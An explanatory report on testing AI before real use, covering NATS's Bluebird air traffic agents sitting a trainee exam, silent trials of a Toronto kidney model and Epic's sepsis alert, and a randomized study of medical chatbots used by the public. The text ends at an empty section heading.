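Air traffic controllers try to resolve conflicts between aircraft minutes before a collision warning could sound. Each controller manages a block of airspace called a sector and tells the pilots in it when to turn, climb or descend. At cruising heights over the UK, controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Their software predicts flight paths and flags possible conflicts, but it does not suggest how to resolve them. Project Bluebird is a British research programme to build software that suggests solutions.

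NATS, the company that controls much of the UK's airspace, runs the project with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. More than 40 experts work on it, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*. They have built several AI "agents", programs that direct simulated aircraft without human help. A fully automatic controller would take a very long time to reach real operations, so the team plans to find out how far automation can go and then turn to more modest uses. Karp and Iannotta, who interviewed the researchers for the magazine *Aerospace America*, report that one such use is decision support, in which the agent would propose an instruction, called a clearance, and the human controller would decide whether to give it.

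### A simulation in which aircraft vary

The agents work in a simulation, or "digital twin", of the airspace above 19,500 feet that London Area Control handles. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how it combines 32 sectors with records of more than 20 million flights. A researcher chooses one or more sectors for an agent to control. Aircraft outside those sectors repeat their recorded flights, and the simulator takes over their movement when they enter.

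Real controllers do not know the exact wind, the weight of each aircraft or how quickly a pilot will act. If simulated aircraft always climbed the same way, an agent could learn to leave gaps that are only just wide enough. The simulation therefore gives the agent a wind forecast but moves the aircraft with a different wind that the agent cannot see. A simple program acts as the pilot and waits before obeying, and researchers can make it misunderstand an instruction.

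Climbs and descents start from EUROCONTROL's standard performance model, which gives one fixed profile for each aircraft type. The team adds variation learned from recorded flights. In a descent, for example, the simulator calculates the drag on the aircraft at altitude h as

D(h) = μ(h) + Σ αᵢ φᵢ(h)

Here μ(h) is the average drag, each φᵢ is a typical pattern of deviation from that average, and the weight αᵢ sets how strongly a given flight shows that pattern. The simulator draws the weights at random from a distribution fitted to real flights, then solves the standard model's energy equations, which keep the result physically plausible. A different draw makes the same Boeing 737 descend a little faster or slower. The simulator varies airspeed in the same way, and in a climb it varies thrust instead of drag.

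Controllers who watched the simulation pointed out that aircraft entered one sector where they never would in reality, and that a sector had the wrong shape. Pepper and colleagues also compared the simulation's average predictions with a week of recorded Boeing 737-800 descents from July 2019. The mean error was 16.8 knots in airspeed, 27% lower than the standard model's 23.0, and 566 feet a minute in rate of descent, 44% lower than the standard model's 1,009. The team also compared the durations of the simulation's random descents with those of real ones to see whether they varied as much. The simulated times would have to shift by about 32 seconds on average to match the recorded ones.

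That is a clear improvement on the industry standard, but an error of 566 feet a minute lasting two minutes would put an aircraft more than 1,000 feet from its predicted height. The test was also fairly easy, because the week falls within the three months that supplied the model's training data, and the researchers used winds reconstructed afterwards, which nobody has during a live flight.

In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence the simulation would need for its intended use and say they do not yet claim to have all of it. For example, the simulation cannot yet represent holding patterns or instructions that take effect only when a condition is met.

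### Machine Basic Training

New NATS trainees take a five-month course called Area Basic. They learn the theory in classrooms, practise on about 30 simulator exercises in Medway, a fictional sector, and then sit final exercises they have not seen before. The course follows requirements set by the UK's aviation regulator. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) turned the practical part of the course into an exam for agents, "Machine Basic Training". They did this because academic researchers often simplify air traffic control to suit their methods, and an agent that solves the simplified problem may be of no use to a controller.

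The practical exam tests 39 of the course's objectives, grouped into six competencies. After 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the team kept four competencies for agents (safety, controlling, planning and coordination) and left out communication and "human factors", which covers a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes.

An agent takes three 30-minute final exercises, which the team keeps hidden from it beforehand. An instructor watches each run and writes a report that grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then considers the reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in all of them to pass. No fixed number of marks guarantees a pass. The assessor can forgive a small, isolated error but will usually fail a candidate who repeats one.

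Published results exist for two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers wrote from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon plans a route and a series of heights for each aircraft, and improves the plans by trying many variations and building on the best ones.

| Competency | What the examiners look for | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
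|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Aircraft stay separated, and would stay separated if no further instructions came | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Accurate, timely instructions that suit each aircraft | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Plans that allow for traffic still to come | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination | Aircraft leave the sector as agreed with the next one | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

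Neither agent passed. Hawk met none of the four competencies in January and three in August, after its developers acted on the examiners' comments. In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their agreed exit heights, and one was so far off that it affected two other sectors. The developers gave exit heights more priority and made Hawk look for conflicts earlier. In August, every aircraft left at the right height. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three final exercises, so Hawk may have sat the same three both times. If so, the August result is weaker evidence of how Hawk would handle new traffic, because its developers had already read detailed reports on those exercises.

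The examiners failed both agents on safety for relying on predictions, although neither let two aircraft get too close. Suppose one aircraft is climbing towards the height of another that will cross its path, and the computer predicts that they will pass 8 miles apart. An agent could let the climb continue, and the prediction could prove correct. A trainee learns to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed, so that they stay apart even if the wind changes or the radio fails. Hawk's examiners noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation in this way, and Falcon's noted several such failures.

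The examiners are right to judge technique, because they could learn almost nothing from counting losses of separation in so short a test. Even if the exercises were a random sample of real traffic, three in a row without a loss would be compatible with a loss in up to 63% of exercises, by the exact form of the rule for clean runs.

Marks for technique depend partly on who gives them, so Carvell and colleagues measured how far instructors agree. At least seven instructors marked each of 19 half-hour runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 0 means no relationship between their rankings and 1 means identical rankings. Instructors were about as consistent when marking agents as when marking trainees. The team calls the agreement strong. It is far better than chance, but a borderline candidate could still do well with one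 instructor and badly with another.

### Planning against the clock

Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, gave another reason for failure in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for CANSO, a trade body of air traffic service providers. One agent planned too slowly to keep up with an exam in real time, so the team limited how far ahead it could look. It then responded quickly but sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and it failed the final assessment. Cannon does not name the agent. Falcon makes long plans like those he describes, but it was satisfactory in coordination, the competency closest to teamwork.

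Developers can easily miss a problem like this because they do much of their work in "fast time". Pepper and colleagues report that the simulation can run a single sector at about 50 times real speed. It automatically scores losses of separation, fuel use, the number of clearances and whether aircraft leave the sector as agreed. The scores do not include the agent's decision time. The agent also interacts with the simulation in steps, and in such a setup the traffic normally waits for the agent's next move.

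In an exam with an instructor watching, the traffic keeps moving while the agent plans. Two jets flying towards each other at 450 knots each close by 7.5 nautical miles in 30 seconds, which is more than the required separation. If an agent needs those 30 seconds to work out a good plan, the plan may no longer apply. A shorter planning horizon speeds up the answer by leaving fewer possibilities to consider, but the agent can then miss a conflict until the easy solutions have gone. For example, it may let an aircraft climb into a free space and find several minutes later that other traffic blocks the way to its agreed exit height. Good fast-time scores for the version with the long horizon do not apply to the version with the shorter horizon used in the exam.

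Cannon concluded from the assessment and the team's analysis that the agent's method was sound and that the real issue was processing power, so the team planned to speed up the code and enter the agent again. That is a sensible fix, but the exam result was still fair because a controller can only use advice that arrives in time. Faster code might restore the long horizon, and another timed exam would show whether it had. Carvell and colleagues report no second attempt by Falcon.

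### What a pass would mean for a machine

A trainee who passes Area Basic is not yet allowed to direct real aircraft, but can move on to more advanced training. NATS can rely on the pass for this purpose partly because people who can do the exercises usually have many other abilities that nobody needs to test, but an agent that can do them may have none of those abilities.

The team deliberately left out some of the missing abilities. The simulator passes an agent's clearance straight to the aircraft, so the agent never has to speak clearly on the radio or notice when a pilot repeats an instruction wrongly. The simulator also keeps the flight records up to date and fills in the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. Human controllers sometimes have to resolve a conflict by negotiating with a neighbouring sector, but the agents' exam does not test this.

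Other abilities, such as noticing faulty data, were never part of the syllabus. A person who sees an aircraft freeze on the radar screen will probably suspect the radar. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of an imagined future trial, describes an agent that keeps making recommendations from delayed or missing data without any obvious sign that something is wrong. The exam gives an agent little chance to fail in this way. It also leaves out the simulation's unpredictable aircraft, because the team copied the college's simulator, in which an aircraft given the same instructions always flies the same way. The copy's average horizontal errors are about a quarter of a nautical mile or less, so agents face nearly the same conflicts as trainees. But trainees have everyday experience of things varying, and an agent tuned on predictable aircraft may not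 cope with unpredictable ones.

People can also explain themselves and learn from criticism. NATS (2026) has used BLADE, a platform that grew out of the Bluebird simulation, to assess people applying to become controllers. *Innovation outside the ops room* (NATS, 2026) describes how applicants talk through their thinking during short runs, receive feedback and then show how they adapt. Hawk, by contrast, improved between January and August because people rewrote its rules. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, also plan to have their agent assessed on "interpretability", which they define as standard phrasing and logical coherence. That would test whether its instructions make sense to a controller, but not whether it could take a correction mid-shift.

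A fail is therefore more informative than a pass. An agent that can't reliably keep aircraft apart in a beginner's exercise is not ready for anything harder, whatever its other abilities. A pass would show that it had mastered those exercises under those conditions. NATS has a record of trainees who passed and went on to do well, but it has no such record for machines.

The exam also has the agent direct traffic alone, whereas its first job may be decision support, advising a controller who can refuse. An agent could pass and still make a controller perform worse, by distracting them or by being right so often that they stop checking. According to the case study of the imagined trial, controllers who mostly monitor a system can lose track of the traffic, and reading the system's explanations takes attention away from the radar.

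In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) took a first step towards testing this by asking controllers to comment aloud as they watched Hawk and Falcon direct simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft each agent was taking into account and showed Falcon's plans. The controllers found this information useful, often for spotting mistakes. For example, Hawk treated one aircraft as a threat because it was catching up with another at 12 knots, even though it would take 25 minutes to gain 5 miles at that speed. Falcon's full plans were harder to take in. The controllers frequently judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and became more negative as the agents repeated mistakes. Because the controllers only watched, the study could not measure whether advice from either agent would have improved their own decisions.

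### The live shadow trial

The project's next planned stage was a silent, or shadow, trial in 2026. As Karp and Iannotta describe it, live flight data would leave the London Area Control Centre at Swanwick through a one-way connection, so that nothing from the experiment could reach the operations room. An agent would use the data to direct digital copies of the aircraft, and the researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. The team had already run an agent on recorded traffic over London, in the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled recorded traffic in the sector above and commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising".

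Live data would test abilities that the exam leaves out. According to Keane and colleagues, these include noticing when data arrive late, recognising traffic outside the range the system was built for, and working with a wind forecast instead of a reconstruction.

Testers can learn less from a shadow trial in air traffic control than in a hospital, where they can compare a hidden prediction with what later happens to the patient. Suppose the agent turns a digital aircraft 20 degrees to the left while the real one flies straight on. At 450 knots, the two are about 26 nautical miles apart after ten minutes. After the turn, testers can see how the agent's plan would have worked out only in simulation, and the real controllers in neighbouring sectors are still responding to the real aircraft. The researchers could avoid this by repeatedly moving the digital aircraft back to the real positions,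 but they would then be judging single clearances and would learn little about long-term planning, which was a weakness of both agents in their first exam.

The partners do not appear to have published results from a live shadow trial by early December 2026. In January, Keane and colleagues wrote that the project had recently gained access to live data and was still developing the ability to use it. In March, NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) reported two awards for the project but did not mention a live trial, and the study that Procter and colleagues released in November used simulated traffic. More testing would follow even a successful shadow trial. IBTimes UK reported that AI would probably work alongside people in operational trials for several years before NATS considered introducing a computer-controlled system.

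## Two hospital prediction models, one run silently before use and one not

In 2020, a team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran a silent trial of a model that had excellent results on archived images and found that it was useless on new ones. No doctor had relied on it yet. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, sold a sepsis alert that hundreds of hospitals had switched on before independent researchers tested it properly.

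### A model that flagged every kidney

Hydronephrosis is swelling of one or both kidneys that occurs when urine does not drain properly. It goes away by itself in some infants, but others need an operation to relieve a blockage. Doctors usually repeat ultrasounds every three to six months for several years. Some children also have a scan that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a catheter.

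In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) wanted to spare some children these tests and get others to surgery sooner. Their model takes two ultrasound images of a kidney, one lengthwise and one in cross-section, and estimates the probability that the kidney is obstructed. They counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for a blockage.

The archive contained 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of them. The team set the alarm threshold to catch about 90% of obstructed kidneys, because a missed obstruction would do the most harm. At that threshold, the model caught 92% of obstructed kidneys and wrongly flagged 31% of unobstructed ones.

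The silent trial lasted from August to December 2020. Doctors treated their patients as usual, while a separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit and later looked up which children had surgery. On these 523 scans, from 150 children, the AUC was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney, including all 387 that did not need surgery. The uncertainty range around the AUC was 0.50 to 0.50. Random guesses would have produced a wider range, so the model was probably giving nearly every scan the same score.

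### Tracing the fault to the image files

"Dataset drift" is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. It can come from new equipment, a different mix of patients, or a change in whom doctors test and treat. The Toronto team found three differences worth investigating. The children in the silent trial were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. Right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed ones, up from 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and normalization.

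The team first tried changing how the model used age and side. Adding both as inputs raised the AUC from 0.50 to 0.51. Setting every child's age to zero, so that the model could not use it, gave 0.57, and doing the same with side gave 0.54. All these versions still flagged nearly every kidney.

The team then found that the original images were JPEGs, which save space by discarding fine detail, while the new ones were PNGs, which keep every pixel value. Processing the PNGs the same way as the originals did not help, but saving the processed images as JPEGs and reloading them raised the AUC to 0.85 with age and side as inputs, and to 0.84 without them.

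| Test of the kidney model | AUC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Other kidneys flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived scans | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
| First silent dataset, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| First silent dataset, age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 100% |
| First silent dataset, age and side added, images saved as JPEGs | 0.85 | 98% | 68% |
| Second silent dataset, same method after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 46% |

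The file format has nothing to do with kidneys. A test on archived images could not have exposed the problem, because the test images came from the same archive as the training images. The experiment shows that the handling of the files caused the problem, but not which property of the files affected the model.

The team had used the same 523 scans to find the fault, so the 0.85 was not an independent result. They then retrained the model on the old and new scans together and ran it silently on another 711 scans from 202 children. Its AUC of 0.91 on those scans is much better evidence that the repair worked. The 711 scans also suggest that which side the kidney was on had never mattered much. Right kidneys made up only 19% of the obstructed ones, further from the original 36% than before, and a version of the model without age or side had an AUC of 0.92.

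The AUC recovered completely, but the final model still wrongly flagged 46% of the kidneys that did not need surgery, compared with 31% in the archive. The threshold was meant to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys but in practice caught 97%, with more false alarms as a result. The clinic needed live data to learn that it might want a higher threshold.

The team also checked whether the model did worse for some groups of patients. It caught the obstruction in all six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls and in the only such scan from a child with swelling on both sides, but these samples are too small to be reassuring. By the exact form of the rule for clean runs, six successes out of six are compatible with missing up to 39% of cases. Even that limit is optimistic, because the rule assumes independent cases, and the 75 scans of obstructed kidneys in the second dataset came from only 28 children.

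### What hidden predictions cannot reveal

Kwong and colleagues also used the trial period to study the people who would use the model or be affected by it. Untrained users needed less than a minute to get a prediction. Of 44 families who answered a questionnaire, 77% said their top priority was knowing whether their child would need surgery, and 68% supported the use of AI in their care. Those who did not support it worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. No family had received a prediction, so these opinions were not based on experience with the model.

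The model was meant to reduce tests and speed up necessary operations, but the trial could not show whether it would do either. A surgeon who saw an 80% probability of obstruction might still order the invasive scan to be safe, or might skip it and operate on a kidney that would have recovered.

The team judged the model by whether surgeons operated, which is also an imperfect standard. They concede that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon, the family's wishes and the guidelines at the time. If surgeons operate on some kidneys that would have healed without surgery, a model that flags those kidneys is still scored as correct.

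An advantage of running the model silently is that its predictions can't affect the outcomes used to check them. Once surgeons can see the predictions, a high score may lead to an operation, which then makes the score look correct.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. The first version was a logistic regression that added up weighted facts from the patient's record to produce a risk score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert, and Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8. Epic had developed the model with data from three health care organizations and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

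Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Across 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.63. With the threshold at six, it generated alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases, about a third, and missed 1,709. The other 6,128 stays with an alert were false alarms, so about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

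Even the correct alerts were often of little use. Only 183 were for patients who did not receive antibiotics in time, the group an alert could most obviously have helped. Staff would have had to look into 38 alerts to find one such patient.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from what each side counted as sepsis, and when. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that Epic had trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized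 it, although clinicians miss some cases. He did not claim that Epic had miscalculated its figures.

### Alerts that follow the doctor

A later Michigan study measured how much the model depended on what doctors had already noticed. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the first version three times on the same 77,582 hospital stays, discarding more of the late predictions each time. They treated four kinds of order as signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood of very sick patients.

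| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so the alerts in the last row were right about as often as alerts for randomly chosen patients would be.

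When a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, a model that uses such orders as inputs raises the patient's score. If the patient turns out to have sepsis, the evaluation counts this as a correct prediction by the model, even though the doctor made it first. Kamran and colleagues call this "label leakage". It could have happened often, because signs of treatment came before the formal criteria were met in 85% of the sepsis cases.

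Some of the drop may occur because the record contains fewer test results early in a stay, which would make any model do worse. An alert that arrives after the first blood test can also still be useful if it brings in a pharmacist or a second nurse. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations using the same model in different workflows had published good results for patients. In a randomized study, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent sepsis alerts to both doctors and pharmacists in an emergency department, and patients there got antibiotics sooner. A low AUC therefore doesn't prove that an alert is useless, but a hospital that installs the software without involving pharmacists can't assume it will get the same benefit.

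The first version's accuracy also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) gives a pooled AUC of 0.65, but the results varied too much for that average to be a reliable estimate for any one hospital. A comparison of nine hospitals, summarized in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

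### The revised model

These results describe the first version of Epic's software. In 2022 the company released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and which each hospital can train on its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

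*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, including Michigan's. The new version was better at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When the researchers set each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7–14% of the old version's.

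The side-by-side comparison shows that the new software does not account for the whole difference between the new figures and the 0.63 from 2021. The old version also did better on these patients than it had in 2021. One likely reason is that the 2026 study included people who came to the emergency department and went home. Many of them are plainly not septic, and even a weak model can rank them correctly.

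A silent trial in Boston shows how much a model's measured performance can depend on which patients are counted. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the new version on local patients and ran it silently for over five months in 2024 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, before the hospital group decided whether to use it. The AUC was 0.89 over all 198,494 visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who are the ones a ward nurse has to worry about.

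The definition of sepsis also changed the result. With the same model and the same patients, the AUC was 0.85 under a definition designed for public health statistics, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.94 under one based on a federal measure of hospital quality. The number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. Comparing two sepsis models therefore requires checking that both studies used the same definition.

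Both studies also tested whether the new version's predictions still depend on doctors already suspecting sepsis. In Wong and colleagues' study, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers measured against the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In Boston, it did not fall when the researchers kept only predictions from before blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they kept only those from before the first lactate test. The new version seems to depend on doctors' suspicions much less than the old one did, though perhaps not in every hospital.

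In Wong and colleagues' study, the new version of the model was already sending alerts to doctors while the old one ran silently in the background. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the researchers' definition of sepsis included those orders, so an alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the new version's accuracy. They found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years at all four sites, which suggests that the effect was small. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that starts using a model without a silent trial may be unable to run one later for the same reason.

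The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, and Epic advises against relying on the score in such cases. The study left these patients out, so its accuracy figures don't apply to them. The study also didn't measure whether the new version saves lives.

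### Why most of the alerts are false alarms

An AUC of 0.89 sounds incompatible with alerts that are usually wrong. The explanation is the base rate, which is the share of patients who have the condition in the first place. In the Boston trial, the base rate was 2.9%. At one of the thresholds Dutta and colleagues examined, the model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 19.3% of everyone else. For 10,000 visits:

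- 290 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 239 of them.
- 9,710 patients do not have sepsis, and the model flags 1,874 of them.
- Of the 2,113 flagged patients, 239 have sepsis, which is 11%.

The model is wrong about fewer than one in five of the patients without sepsis. But there are 33 times as many of them as there are patients with sepsis, so their false alarms swamp the correct ones. In general, if p is the base rate, s the share of real cases that the model catches and f the share of other patients that it wrongly flags, then

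share of alerts that are correct = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

If 30% of patients had sepsis and the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it just as well, 65% of its alerts would be correct. For half the alerts to be correct at the real base rate, f would have to fall from 19.3% to about 2.5% without the model missing any more cases. Raising the threshold can reduce f, but the model then catches fewer patients with sepsis.

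The kidney model's results showed the same effect. Between the first silent dataset, with the images corrected, and the second, the share of healthy kidneys that the model wrongly flagged fell from 68% to 46%. But the share of its flags that were correct also fell, from about a third to a fifth, because obstructed kidneys made up 26% of the first dataset and only 11% of the second. A hospital that tracked only the share of correct flags would have concluded that the model had got worse.

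A model's measured accuracy also depends on what is counted. A sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a typical patient at Michigan had 93 of them. When Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each high score within 12 hours, they found one true case for every 21 to 35 high scores. A hospital can reduce the number of alerts by suppressing repeats for eight hours after the first, but this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

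Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on the consequences of each one. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial X-ray program silently at seven National Health Service (NHS) trusts in Greater Manchester. The program can detect 124 kinds of abnormality, and the hospitals had to decide which ones should move an X-ray up the radiologist's queue. One of the researchers worked for the program's maker.

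The team estimated how often each abnormality appeared in 1,282 archived X-rays of people with lung cancer and in 13,802 ordinary ones from the silent period. With 18 abnormalities on the list, the program would catch 91% of the cancers and flag 11% of ordinary X-rays. With 41, it would catch 97% and flag 38%. The hospitals' specialists chose 32, which would catch 96% and flag 22%. If 1% of the ordinary X-rays showed a cancer, as the team assumed, only about 4% of the flags would be correct.

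That is a worse rate than the sepsis model's, but it may be much more tolerable, because a false flag here leads a radiologist to read a harmless X-ray earlier than necessary, while a false sepsis alert interrupts a nurse and can lead to unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics. The 96% is probably optimistic, since a radiologist had already reported an abnormality for every archived cancer. The silent trial did not follow the 13,802 patients to see who had cancer.

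### TREWS, a sepsis alert studied in live use

People often contrast Epic's first model with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed its live use at five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics, they compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjusting for how sick the patients were, they found that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group.

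The TREWS study measured a patient outcome, survival, which none of the accuracy studies of Epic's model did. But clinicians did not confirm alerts at random. They may confirm faster when the case is clear and the ward is calm, and both would help the patient even without an alert. Adjustment can correct for recorded factors such as age and blood pressure, but not for how busy the nurse was. And since every patient in the comparison had an alert, the study shows at most that a prompt response to TREWS is associated with better survival. It doesn't show how many of the patients would have died at a hospital without TREWS.

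In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) attributes much of the apparent success of TREWS to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it. That is plausible, but as Mirugwe admits, the two systems also differ in their training data, what they predict and how much support they had from their hospitals. Mirugwe also misreads the AUC of 0.87 from the Kamran study as the share of high-risk patients that Epic's model identified. That share was 79%, and it would have been lower without predictions made after doctors had begun treatment.

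### What silent trials have measured so far

A team led from Adelaide University reviewed the silent trials of medical AI published from 2015 to 2025. Their paper, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, appeared in *Nature Health* in 2026. Of the 891 articles they found, 75 met their criteria. Researchers used different names for these trials and gave different reasons for running them, and no formal guidelines existed.

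The large majority of the 75 papers reported the AUC and similar measures of accuracy. Far fewer described checking the model's output against the actual conditions of patients at that hospital, and how thoroughly they did so varied widely. The reviewers found relatively little discussion of how staff would interact with the tool, or whether anyone had consulted staff or patients. Lana Tikhomirov, one of the reviewers, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures "that weren't clinically useful". The group is now writing guidance and would like silent trials to become mandatory.

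The Toronto kidney trial did better than most in this respect because its researchers timed the software and asked families for their views. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the trial, also worked on the review.

Hospitals could learn more about workflow from a silent trial without showing anyone a prediction. The computer records the time of every hidden alert, and the patient's record contains the time of every order. A hospital can compare these times to count how many alerts would have come after the doctor had acted, as Kamran and colleagues did with old records. It can also work out how many alerts each nurse would have received on a night shift, and whether anyone on duty was free to respond when they came.

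## Medical chatbots, written test cases and real users

A medical chatbot often advises patients directly, whereas a sepsis alert goes to nurses and doctors, who can check it against the patient in front of them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a stomach ache has to work out which symptoms to mention, understand the reply and decide whether to see a doctor, usually without medical training. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI figures reported in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

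Researchers have usually tested these chatbots without patients. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026) reviewed 247 studies from a January 2025 search and found that accuracy was the most common measure, used in 143 of them. MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, is a popular source of test material. An exam question describes the patient in a tidy paragraph that contains the facts needed for the answer. Such questions skip the work of turning a vague worry into a clear case, which *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the "preformulation gap".

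### A randomized test with the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2025 preprint that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026, tested whether chatbots help ordinary people with that work. Bean, Payne and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to act as the patient.

Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which included gallstones, pneumonia, a common cold and bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details about the patient's life, so that participants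 had to pick out what mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, each running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each participant did up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The course of action was correct if it matched the doctors' choice, and the conditions were correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

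The team also gave the models the same scenarios without a human user, and tried exam questions and simulated users, two common substitutes for human testing.

| Test | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| MedQA questions on the same conditions | Usually above the 60% pass mark (a single exam score) | — |
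| Simulated users with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real users with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Real users with their usual sources | A little under half | No significant difference from chatbot users |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which is the source of the table's "a little under half". People with a chatbot therefore did worse than people with a search engine at naming a condition, and no better at choosing a course of action. With 600 answers per group, the study could have missed a difference of about five percentage points in the course of action, so a small benefit is still possible there.

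The drop from 95% to 34% probably exaggerates how much worse the users did than the model. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, so a model that lists several possibilities has more chances to match than a person who names one or two. This doesn't affect the comparison between the users and the control group, because the same rule applied to both.

The models were much weaker at choosing a course of action, even when tested without users. GPT-4o chose correctly 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 48.8%, but neither model's users differed significantly from the control group. A hospital or health service that picked GPT-4o for its 16-point lead might have gained nothing from it.

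### Where the right answer got lost

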